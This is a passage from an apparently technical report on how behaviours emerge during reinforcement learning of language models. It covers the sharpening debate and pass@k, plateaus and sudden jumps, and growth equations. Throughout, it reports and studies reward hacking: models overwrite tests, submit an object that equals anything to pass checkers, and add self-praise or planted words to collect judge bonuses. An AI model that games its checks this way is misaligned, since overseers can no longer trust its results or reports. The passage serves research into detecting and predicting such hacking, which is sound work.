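*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives a similar example for problem-solving. A model that solves one problem once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000 will most likely solve neither in 256 attempts at each. In 4,096 attempts at each, it has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second. Over 25,600 training rollouts, a behaviour with the higher rate would appear about 26 times, while one with the lower rate would most likely never appear.

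The base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B never produced the word "wait" in 424,454 tokens, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.007 per thousand tokens. At that rate, about 0.35% of 500-token answers would contain the word, or nearly 30 of the 8,192 answers sampled at each step of the original training. So even though the word is absent after training, the model may have sampled it many times during training without the training favouring it.

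### Estimating hack rates too small to count

Direct counting becomes impractical for very rare hacks. To bound a rate at one in a million, a developer would need about three million answers without a hack. EleutherAI tried to avoid this with importance sampling, which draws samples from another source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference.

The researchers began by fine-tuning a copy of the model, the donor, on programs that exploited a flawed checker, leaving out any reasoning. They then had the donor reason before answering. It still produced working exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually made the intention plain. From these cases they took the first few words of reasoning, put them at the start of the original model's reasoning, and let the original model finish the answer. Finally, they checked whether the result was an exploit and weighted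 each success by how likely the original model was to have begun that way by itself:

estimated rate = (1/m) × Σ E_i × p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Here m is the number of attempts, y_i is the borrowed opening in attempt i, and E_i is 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 if not. The probability of the opening is p(y_i) under the original model and q(y_i) under the donor. If each opening is 10,000 times less probable under the original model than under the donor, and a fifth of the attempts end in exploits, the estimate is 0.2 / 10,000, or one in 50,000. A few hundred attempts are enough to get this estimate.

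The method works well only if the borrowed openings resemble what the original model would write, so the donor's training did not target the reasoning. The donor's five-word openings were typically about 400,000 times more probable under the original model than openings Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the purpose, and they led to exploits more often.

EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates from direct sampling at successive checkpoints of its fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B:

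| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of between several hundred and 100,000. In theory the formula is right on average, but that average depends on rare samples with huge weights, which a small set usually misses. The donor's openings also stated a plan to exploit, whereas in most early exploits the model reasoned innocently and happened to write code that passed. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits that direct sampling found had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, that share was down to 16.7%.

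How often a hack occurs before training depends on what counts as the hack. An accidental exploit earns as much reward as a deliberate one, so reinforcement learning could start from accidents that look nothing like the strategy that later dominates. Searching a base model's reasoning for scheming would miss these accidents.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Ranking the exploits by their trend over the first three checkpoints correctly placed every kind that later passed 10% above every kind that didn't. With only the first two checkpoints, the ranking had some errors. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. There were 16 cases, and most of those that stayed below 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits. Four kinds of exploit didn't appear in direct sampling before checkpoint 25. With 64 attempts at each of 62 problems, this puts an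 upper limit of about 0.08% on their average rate, which is close to the starting rate of the LeetCode hack.

### Whether RLVR only sharpens the base model

For reasoning, the third version of the claim is called "sharpening", and it is disputed. It holds that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce and adds no new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and at large k it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

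On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

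A model given enough attempts will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 school problems and, leaving out one ambiguous case, for 5 of 6 competition problems. They also tested a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs. It scored above the base model at every k, so the measure can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Their check on whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers is weaker, because it used only two problems and 16 answers from each model.

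More recent papers support this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains such results as polarisation, in which training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside exploration, training can only reweight what the model already samples.

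Yang's reanalysis shows that many of the published crossovers are too weak to support a conclusion. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with the answer-length limits usual in such work. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, which did not survive correction for the number of tests. The length limit can also create or hide a crossover, because base models tend to ramble and reach the limit more often. One model showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, one without statistical support at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

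With long answers and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base models at some k between about 11 and 63. One was ProRL, whose developers had argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Two 7-billion-parameter models did not detectably fall behind. In a separate test, Yang trained a small model with four variants of GRPO and sampled up to 4,096 answers to each of the hardest problems. All four variants dropped below the base model at around k = 200 and stayed below it, but at k = 4,096 the gap was 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, too small to distinguish from zero.

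*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) presents evidence that RLVR can expand the set of problems a model solves. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts become solvable during ordinary RLVR, although losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain. The paper describes these as problems that the base model "cannot reach at all", but 256 failures can't establish that. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256. The number of newly solved problems should therefore be compared with the number the base model would solve given another 256 attempts at each. Similarly, when models are trained on tasks with a pass@128 of zero, the base model's success rate on those tasks could be as high as 2.3%.

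The dispute is about which problems a model can solve, but the model might also learn new methods for problems it could already solve, or apply existing methods to new problems. The sharpening account could therefore be right about coverage without explaining where a habit like backtracking came from. The evidence still favours a modest form of the third version. Before training, the model could already do most of what RLVR improves if given a few hundred samples, and the apparent exceptions mostly involve rates too low to distinguish from zero with that many samples.

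Yang's data also show that the starting success rate alone determines little about the outcome of training. ProRL's base model solved each of two problems from the same competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the models that fell behind, the whole loss came from the 2–3% of problems that the trained model no longer solved at all, usually because it had settled on one wrong answer. In about half of those cases, it was the wrong answer that the base model had given most often. Hard problems became easier on average, but what happened to a rare correct solution depended on the competing answers as well as on how rare it was.

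## What happens during the plateau

Waiting for a first lucky sample can explain only a small part of the plateau before the test-overwriting hack on LeetCode. The length of that wait depends on how often the model tries to hack before training and how many answers are sampled per step. The model tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, and each step sampled 256 answers, so an attempt should have turned up every four or five steps. The hack still needed 80 to 100 steps to take hold. Some early attempts probably failed, as many did in Wu and Tang's runs, and growth from such a low rate stays invisible on a percentage scale for a long time.

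Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting rate can take substantially longer to reach onset, and that the training recipe also affects the timing. Some hacks have no plateau. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models found some exploits by chance, for instance when they graded their own work, but cheating on proxy metrics earned reward from the start and became dominant without models having to discover it.

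### From no passes to nearly all

The clearest plateau in reasoning appears in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), where it ended in a jump after about 450 training steps. The training problems came from DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems grouped into families by solution method. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for these factories so that it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In the family called HAS, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

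Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 HAS test problems in 128 attempts at each. By the rule of three, zero successes in 12,800 attempts puts its average success rate below about 0.023%. At that upper limit, training with 768 rollouts per step would still produce a success every five or six steps. But GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, so the true rate was probably much lower.

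Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Even when no program passes every test, some pass more than others, so the advantages are no longer all zero. Performance improved for about 100 steps with this partial credit, then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. After this warm-up, they returned to the pass/fail reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

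The model probably succeeded occasionally during those 450 steps. Even a rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 full passes over the period. More direct evidence comes from a variant of the run in which the researchers saved successful answers and added up to three of them to the rollouts whenever the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, which could only happen if there were successes to save. In this report's terms, most of the plateau came after discovery.

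Steady growth doesn't explain the jump well either. A climb from 0.01% to 1% over 450 steps adds about 4.6 to the log-odds, and at that pace reaching 99% would take another 900 steps. Sun and colleagues describe the climb as sudden, so growth must have sped up. One plausible reason is that all 742 training problems in the family have the same kind of solution, so learning to solve one helps with the others. The LeetCode loophole is similar because one trick works on every problem. In a large mixed set, as Sun and colleagues point out, any single hard problem comes up too rarely for growth to speed up this way, and an average over the set would hide the jump anyway.

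The pattern appears in more than one model and more than one task. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model made a similar jump on HAS. On programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving polygons, Qwen3-4B-Instruct jumped to a full-pass rate of about 70% near step 200. This run skipped the warm-up because the model could already solve some of the basic problems.

### New ability or amplified fragments

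Sun and colleagues regard the HAS result as discovery of a strategy that the base model could not execute. Each stage of training looks like amplification, because the warm-up amplified partly correct programs that the model could already write, and the pass/fail stage amplified the success rate that the warm-up had made non-zero. Yet by the end, the model reliably did something that never appeared in 12,800 samples from the starting model. The run as a whole therefore contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning only amplifies what ordinary sampling would find. The run with the pass/fail reward alone is consistent with that claim, since training had nothing to amplify and achieved nothing.

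The warm-up does not always lead to a full solution. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test. A program that rejects every robot also earns partial credit, because it passes every test where rejection is the right answer, but improving it may not bring the model closer to a real solution. This may be why the warm-up on HAS stalled, though the pass rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

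Practice on another task worked as well as partial credit, but only if the two tasks were closely related. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on some basic task families, then on either REGEX, where the factory must recognise patterns of colours, or COMPR, where it must read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but the model trained on REGEX went on to master HAS almost completely, while the one trained on COMPR stayed at low pass rates. So what a model learns before the jump matters, as well as how many answers it samples.

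Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same thing with a different puzzle. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. When trained on these graphs alone, it never succeeded and so never received a reward. When half of the training problems were smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, it learned to solve the large ones too. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, so its ability on the large graphs had grown from zero without any reward for solving them.

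Adding other easy graphs to the mixture didn't help, because the model learned methods that fail on the large graphs. With two-branch graphs, it learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With graphs whose branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried methods meant to reward intermediate steps, and these failed, although partial credit had worked on HAS. Two of the methods score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct final answer. If no continuation ever reaches one, every step has the same value and the model learns nothing. Partial credit on HAS counts passed tests, which varies even among failed attempts, so the model can still learn from them.

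### Hidden progress in theory

Sun and colleagues call their jump "grokking", a term from supervised learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the standard case, in which a small network learns addition modulo some number. The network soon gets its training examples right but stays near chance on new ones for a long time, then improves sharply. Measurements inside the network show that the mechanism for the general solution grows gradually throughout the plateau.

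This shows that a flat curve can hide steady learning, but according to the survey, researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in closed domains like this one. The case also differs from reinforcement learning because a supervised network receives the correct answer to every training example at every step. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that all fail provides no learning signal, so any hidden progress has to come from another source.

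*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* offers a theory of where it could come from. In the task it analyses, a prompt gives a starting state and a list of L operations, and the model must apply the operations in order. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. The model, a transformer with a single attention layer, can already apply any one operation. It has to learn which operation to use at each step, and before training it attends to all of them equally.

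Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one, and let d be the number of possible states. The expected reward on a chain of length L is then approximately

1/d + (1 − 1/d) × Δ^L

where 1/d is the chance of a lucky guess. The gradient that improves the model's attention is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The factor Δ^L makes success depend steeply on length, as these values show:

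| Δ | Chain of 5 | Chain of 15 | Chain of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

Early in training, long chains give practically no reward or gradient. The contrast is even sharper in the theory than in the table, because a longer list also makes the right operation harder to pick out, which lowers Δ.

Training on a mixture of lengths can overcome this, since all lengths rely on the same attention mechanism. Training on short chains raises Δ, which gradually makes longer chains learnable. Suppose the mixture contains chains of length 5 and 15. When Δ reaches 0.9, the model already succeeds on the longer chains about a fifth of the time, and it can still learn a lot from the shorter ones. Progress therefore moves smoothly from one length to the next, a pattern known in the theory as a relay.

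Suppose the mixture contains only chains of length 5 and 45. At a Δ of 0.9, the long chains still hardly ever succeed, so the short chains alone have to raise Δ close to 0.99. By then, the factor 1 − Δ has shrunk their gradient to about a sixth of its value at 0.9, so learning slows before the long chains begin to succeed. The reward on the long chains stays flat, and the little reward there is comes from lucky guesses, which carry no useful information. Meanwhile, training on the short chains continues to improve the model's attention, even though the model seems to have mastered them long ago. Once the long chains begin to succeed, they add their own gradient and the reward rises sharply.

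Experiments testing the theory on real models give stronger evidence for the delay than for the sudden jump. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three- or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 steps, but when it trained on five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When it trained on mixtures with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, it learned to solve longer problems one length after another. With large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the next length stayed on a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest never rose above zero.

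The relay also depends on easy and hard problems differing only in length, but in practice they often need different skills. *POPE* (2026) describes the opposite of a relay in ordinary mixtures, a feedback loop in which the model gets sharper on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. Practice on Prakash and Buvanesh's two-branch graphs, for example, taught the model a habit that hurts its performance on the larger graphs.

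### What a shortcut would change

The theory explicitly rules out shortcuts by assuming that applying the operations in the wrong order, or repeating some of them, almost never leads to the right final state. Under this assumption, a model that gets a reward has nearly always followed the intended steps. In reward hacking, the model gets the reward without following them, so the theory as it stands does not apply to hacks.

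The formula suggests what would happen without this assumption, though this is an inference. Suppose every problem had a loophole that took two steps to exploit, and Δ was 0.9. Exploiting the loophole would work about 81% of the time, while an honest solution of 45 steps would work about 0.9% of the time. The gradient towards the hack would not shrink with the length of the problem, so the hack would need no relay from easy problems to hard ones. The gaps in difficulty that cause plateaus in the theory would therefore not delay it.

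Rewards for a hack would also add up, because a hack works the same way each time, whereas lucky guesses have nothing in common for training to reinforce. A plateau before a hack would therefore need another cause, and the obvious candidate is that the model rarely tries the hack. The theory leaves this out because it assumes the model always attempts the intended task and fails only in carrying it out. If rarity is the cause, a plateau before a simple hack should depend mainly on how often the model tries the hack and whether those attempts earn reward. A plateau before a difficult solution should depend mainly on how well the model executes each step. Execution should also matter more for a hack that needs many steps than for a simple one.

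### A possible precursor to hacking

The best evidence that models learn something relevant before they visibly hack comes from the coding experiments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, trained on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three loopholes, including an object that counts as equal to anything. A three-stage build-up preceded sustained hacking at about step 164.

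To measure the build-up, the researchers showed each checkpoint the same tasks with ready-made solutions. They asked it whether each solution solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass the tests without solving the task. Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The summary score was the share of ready-made hacks for which a checkpoint earned at least 4 on all three questions.

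This score predicted later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of their rollouts, those with the lowest scores had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those with the highest scores. Two checkpoints with similarly low hack rates could therefore be at very different points on the plateau.

It is less certain that this knowledge causes the hacking. The model's ability to judge its own code rose first, but that ability also helps with honest solving, which was improving until about step 100. The model had also begun to hack before it could explain hacks well. In one example from step 40, it submitted the object that equals everything and apparently believed the solution was valid. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Rewards for accidental hacks, which were still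 too rare to notice, may therefore have taught the model some of its reasoning about exploits.

An intervention provides some causal evidence. Removing the three corresponding directions from the model's internal activations reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely changed its coding accuracy without an evaluator, which went from 61% to 59%. But the directions came from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was well established, so the result shows that established hacking depends on them, not whether hacking could have started without them. Removing them also increased ordinary failures, so the effect was not specific to hacks.

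A further experiment shows that a model can retain much of what it learned about hacking even when it rarely hacks. At about step 180, with the hack rate at 40%, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with the true one. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the summary score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps.

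The model's head start of 3% does not explain how quickly hacking spread this time. Its log-odds of hacking rose by about 0.11 per step. At that rate, the original run would have had to start with a hack rate of about one in 150 million to reach 25% only at step 164, but the model was already producing hacks by step 40. Something from the earlier training made the hack spread faster the second time. The experiment can't show whether this learning happened during the first plateau, because the model had already been hacking openly for some time before the switch.

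### Finding a bias and exploiting it

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates how soon a model finds a flaw from how fast it then exploits it. In its training environment, CHERRL, a language model judge scores answers against a list of criteria. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contains a planted feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the model begins to collect the bonus at the expense of quality.

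The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task, answering health questions and following instructions. It planted four features in each kind, one per run, for a total of eight runs. The model learned to hack in six of them. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature occurred in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking.

| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
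|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor answers. For example, if 10% of poor answers praised themselves, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of good ones did. CHERRL concludes that a model finds a flaw sooner when the planted feature is more common in good answers. Training then reinforces the feature along with those answers, whereas a feature of poor answers has to earn enough extra reward to offset what those answers lose.

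That explanation is plausible for self-praise, but the evidence for a general rule is weak because there are only six runs, and the two with self-praise account for much of the pattern. The researchers also varied the size of the bonus for two of the features, and the pattern partly reversed. With a bonus of either 0.3 or 1.0, the rigid format had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on health questions, but its onset was about 190 steps later. The starting rate could also explain some of the differences, since a feature associated with poor answers may also be rare at the start.

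The researchers attribute the absence of hacking in two runs to the hack's rarity. They had planted blessing phrases in the instruction task for one run and a rigid format in the health task for the other. In both, the scores with and without the bonus stayed close to the end. The researchers suspect that longer training would have led to hacking, but they did not test this. A plateau may never end, so we can't tell from a run that stops during one whether hacking would have emerged later.

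After onset, hacking spread quickly in most runs, including those in which it had begun late. The researchers report that its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every case except the rigid format. They suggest that this format is hard to produce. When they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it supplied the particular words every time, the blessing phrases 99% of the time and the self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. A larger bonus barely affected the format's growth, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier. For the particular words on health questions, onset moved from step 133 with the smallest bonus to step 70 with the largest.

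Growth in log-odds also sped up during the self-praise runs. On health questions, the loosest of the twelve pairs of thresholds puts the onset at step 460 and the strictest puts it at step 466. So within about seven steps, either the share of all answers that earned the bonus rose from under 16% to at least 24%, or the share of top-scoring answers with self-praise rose from under 15% to at least 30%. Either change means that log-odds rose by at least 0.07 per step. If they had risen that fast from the start of the run, the starting rate would have been below one in a hundred trillion, but self-praise was common enough in the first 60 steps for the researchers to calculate an odds ratio.

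The bonus may have mattered more as training went on. GRPO compares answers within a group, so when the answers differ widely in quality, a bonus of 0.5 is only one of several factors that determine which answers are reinforced. As their quality evens out, the bonus accounts for more of the difference in reward. This is a conjecture, but the rewards CHERRL records would be enough to check it.

### Behaviours a model can't produce and behaviours it rarely produces

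The curves for HAS and self-praise both stay flat for a long time, then rise too fast for steady growth. Directly asking for each behavior shows that the plateaus had different causes. Qwen3-4B nearly always complied when asked for self-praise, so training had to make it use an ability it already had. The closely related Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts to write a HAS program on request, so training had to build that ability.

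This difference does not match the one between reasoning and hacking. Reflection is closer to self-praise than to HAS, since the small Qwen2.5 model that Zhu and colleagues tested seldom reflected on its own but did so much more often when given suitable text to continue. Some hacks are closer to HAS. In the precursor experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the coding model scored only 0.10 on the questions about exploits and ended with a hack rate of 8%, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.78 and reached 65%. The smaller model probably lacked the skill to exploit the loopholes.

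The remedy for a long plateau also depends on its cause. Partial credit and closely related easier problems helped when an ability was missing. When a behaviour was merely rare, a hint could be enough, such as the prompts that described the hacks in the British replication of Anthropic's experiment. These measures would make unwanted strategies appear sooner as well as wanted ones.

We don't yet know whether reasoning gains have an internal build-up like the one before hacking. The theory predicts one, and the result from the model that learned to solve large graphs by practising on small ones also suggests one. But Sun and colleagues recorded only pass rates during their plateau. Asking their checkpoints questions about HAS programs, like those the coding model answered about exploits, would show whether the model had begun to recognise a correct factory before it could build one.

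## How a rewarded behaviour spreads

In a very simple model, we can calculate exactly how a behaviour grows once it starts to earn reward. The calculation shows that reinforcement alone can produce a long plateau followed by a jump, without any hidden progress during the plateau.

### One behaviour, two options

Suppose a model has two options on every prompt. It can show some behaviour, which earns a reward of 1, or not show it, which earns 0. A single adjustable number, the log-odds z, sets the probability p of the behaviour:

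p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the two-option case of a softmax policy, which turns scores into probabilities. A policy-gradient method such as GRPO changes z in proportion to each rollout's advantage, multiplied by how strongly z affects that rollout's log-probability. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward p, both numbers are 1 − p for a rollout with the behaviour and −p for a rollout without it. The first kind occurs with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the average push on z is

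p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With a learning rate η, the log-odds therefore grow at a rate of ηp(1 − p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives the growth equation for plain policy gradient:

dp/dt = η[p(1 − p)]²

A rare behaviour spreads slowly for two reasons. It seldom appears, so training seldom reinforces it, and while it is rare, an increase in its log-odds barely raises its probability.

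GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, which is √(p(1 − p)) here. That removes part of the first brake:

dp/dt = η[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

A third method, natural gradient, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's output probabilities and not by how much it changes the parameters. In this model it divides the push on z by p(1 − p), so the log-odds grow at a constant rate:

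dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)

This is logistic growth, the steady climb in log-odds from the earlier table. Its general form is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type with a constant advantage spreads through a population. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the GRPO equation for the share of wrong answers, which shrinks according to the same law that describes the growth in the share of right answers.

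Integrating each equation from the starting rate p₀ to one half gives the time T to onset:

- Plain gradient: ηT = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)
- Normalised advantage: ηT = 2(1 − 2p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀))
- Natural gradient: ηT = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

For a rare behaviour, these times scale with 1/p₀, 1/√p₀ and ln(1/p₀).

| Starting rate | Plain gradient | Normalised advantage | Natural gradient |
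|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 | 9.2 |

The times are in units of 1/η, and η means something different in each method, so times can only be compared within a column. If a behaviour's frequency is 0.01% instead of 1%, the plateau is about 93 times as long under the first law, 10 times as long under the second and twice as long under the third.

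Under the first two laws, growth in log-odds speeds up by itself as the behaviour becomes more common. The estimate of another 900 steps for the climb from 1% to 99% on HAS, the factory-programming task, assumed logistic growth. The climb would take about 100 steps with a normalised advantage and about 10 with a plain gradient. The sudden rise on HAS is therefore weak evidence that anything other than ordinary reinforcement was happening during the plateau.

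The slow start is a known weakness of softmax policies. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes how slowly policy gradient raises the probability of an action that has become rare, even after a change in payoffs makes it the best one. To fix this, the paper proposes an algorithm closer to the replicator equation.

Full GRPO also has a clipping rule and a penalty for moving away from the reference copy of the model. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping does not change the main trend as long as updates are small. The penalty matters more in the long run. Mroueh shows that with it, the success rate settles at a fixed level.

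### The same growth for right and wrong

The only property of a behaviour that enters these equations is its reward, so checking a derivation and overwriting a test would follow the same curve if they had the same starting rate and earned the same reward.

Rad and colleagues extend the GRPO equation to a check that makes mistakes. They define J as the share of right answers the check accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, right answers come to dominate, and if it is negative, wrong answers do. With a J of 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect check but reaches the same end point. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards, and as predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

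Their result assumes that errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. It therefore gives less protection against hacking than it may seem to. Suppose a check accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.99. If that 1% consists entirely of one exploit that always passes, the exploit earns as much reward as a right answer and spreads just as well, even though the check is accurate on average.

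Reinforcement learning can also spread habits that were never rewarded. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Refusing B questions was never rewarded, but it spread because it was part of the character whose answers to A questions were rewarded.

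### A test with secretly rewarded words

The growth equations predict how the starting rate affects onset, and one experiment varies the starting rate while keeping the rest of the training nearly fixed. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that develops reinforcement-learning tools, reports on runs in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to write a story about an ancient forest. The company rewarded the model for using a particular word that the prompt didn't mention. Each run rewarded a different word and used 100 training steps, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

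A planted word is an easy hack to measure because it is either in the story or not. "Whisper" was already in 84% of stories before training, so it provides no evidence about onset. The other five words were rarer. Prime Intellect published the first three columns below. The last three are newly calculated from its figures, and each is the observed number of steps divided by the time one equation predicts, in units of 1/η. If an equation is right, its column should be constant.

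| Word | Starting rate | Steps to half | Natural gradient | Normalised advantage | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.66 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | over 15 | over 1.9 | over 0.15 |

The logistic law of natural gradient fits the two most common words well, but not the rarer ones. Based on those two words, it predicts that "Tuesday" should have reached half of the stories in about 28 steps, but it was at 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The plain-gradient law errs in the other direction, predicting that "Tuesday" should take 39 times as long as "forgotten", when the real ratio was a little over 9. The law for normalised advantages predicts a ratio of 8, and the values in its column vary by a factor of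 only 1.7.

Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above a starting rate of about 1% and flatter below it. Only two words support the log-linear part, and the flatter part is hard to reconcile with the figures. From "midnight" to "forgotten", each doubling of the starting rate saved about 3 steps. From "tuesday" to "copper", a single doubling saved more than 55. However, "ocean" was 1.5 times as common as "copper" and saved only one more step.

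The plain-gradient law fits the word experiment worst, though it should apply if the run used the trainer's default advantage. Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms*, a page of documentation for the company's training software, defines that default as the reward minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation. A later page, *Algorithms*, describes the same default. Either the run departed from the default, or something outside the two-option model sped up the rare words.

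One possible explanation is that the software discards rollouts with an advantage of zero, which carry no information, and averages the update over the rest. Its later documentation lists this as the default. If the word "Tuesday" was the only thing that affected the reward, the software would drop every group of stories without it. A batch with a single "Tuesday" could then change the model about as much as a batch with several. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, could have a similar effect, since common optimisers enlarge the steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been small. Prime Intellect's report of the experiment does not name the optimiser.

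### When the word hardly ever appears

The equations assume smooth growth, but a model can only be reinforced for words it has written. If each step used 128 stories, a word with a starting rate of 0.16% would have appeared an average of 0.2 times per step. "Copper" would have appeared 0.4 times, "ocean" 0.6 times, "midnight" twice and "forgotten" ten times. The logistic law fits the words that appeared at least once in most steps, but not the others.

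Waiting for the first appearance explains little of the delay, since even "Tuesday" would have needed only five or six steps on average to appear. But the waits for the second and third appearances are nearly as long, because a rare word is still rare after one reinforcement. A simple model of this assumes that a word's log-odds rise by the same amount in every step in which it appears, however often, and don't change in other steps. At the growth rate of the two most common words, "ocean" would then reach 50% after roughly 27 steps, "copper" after 31 and "Tuesday" after 45. These estimates are closer to the observed 44, 45 and over 100 steps, but still much too low.

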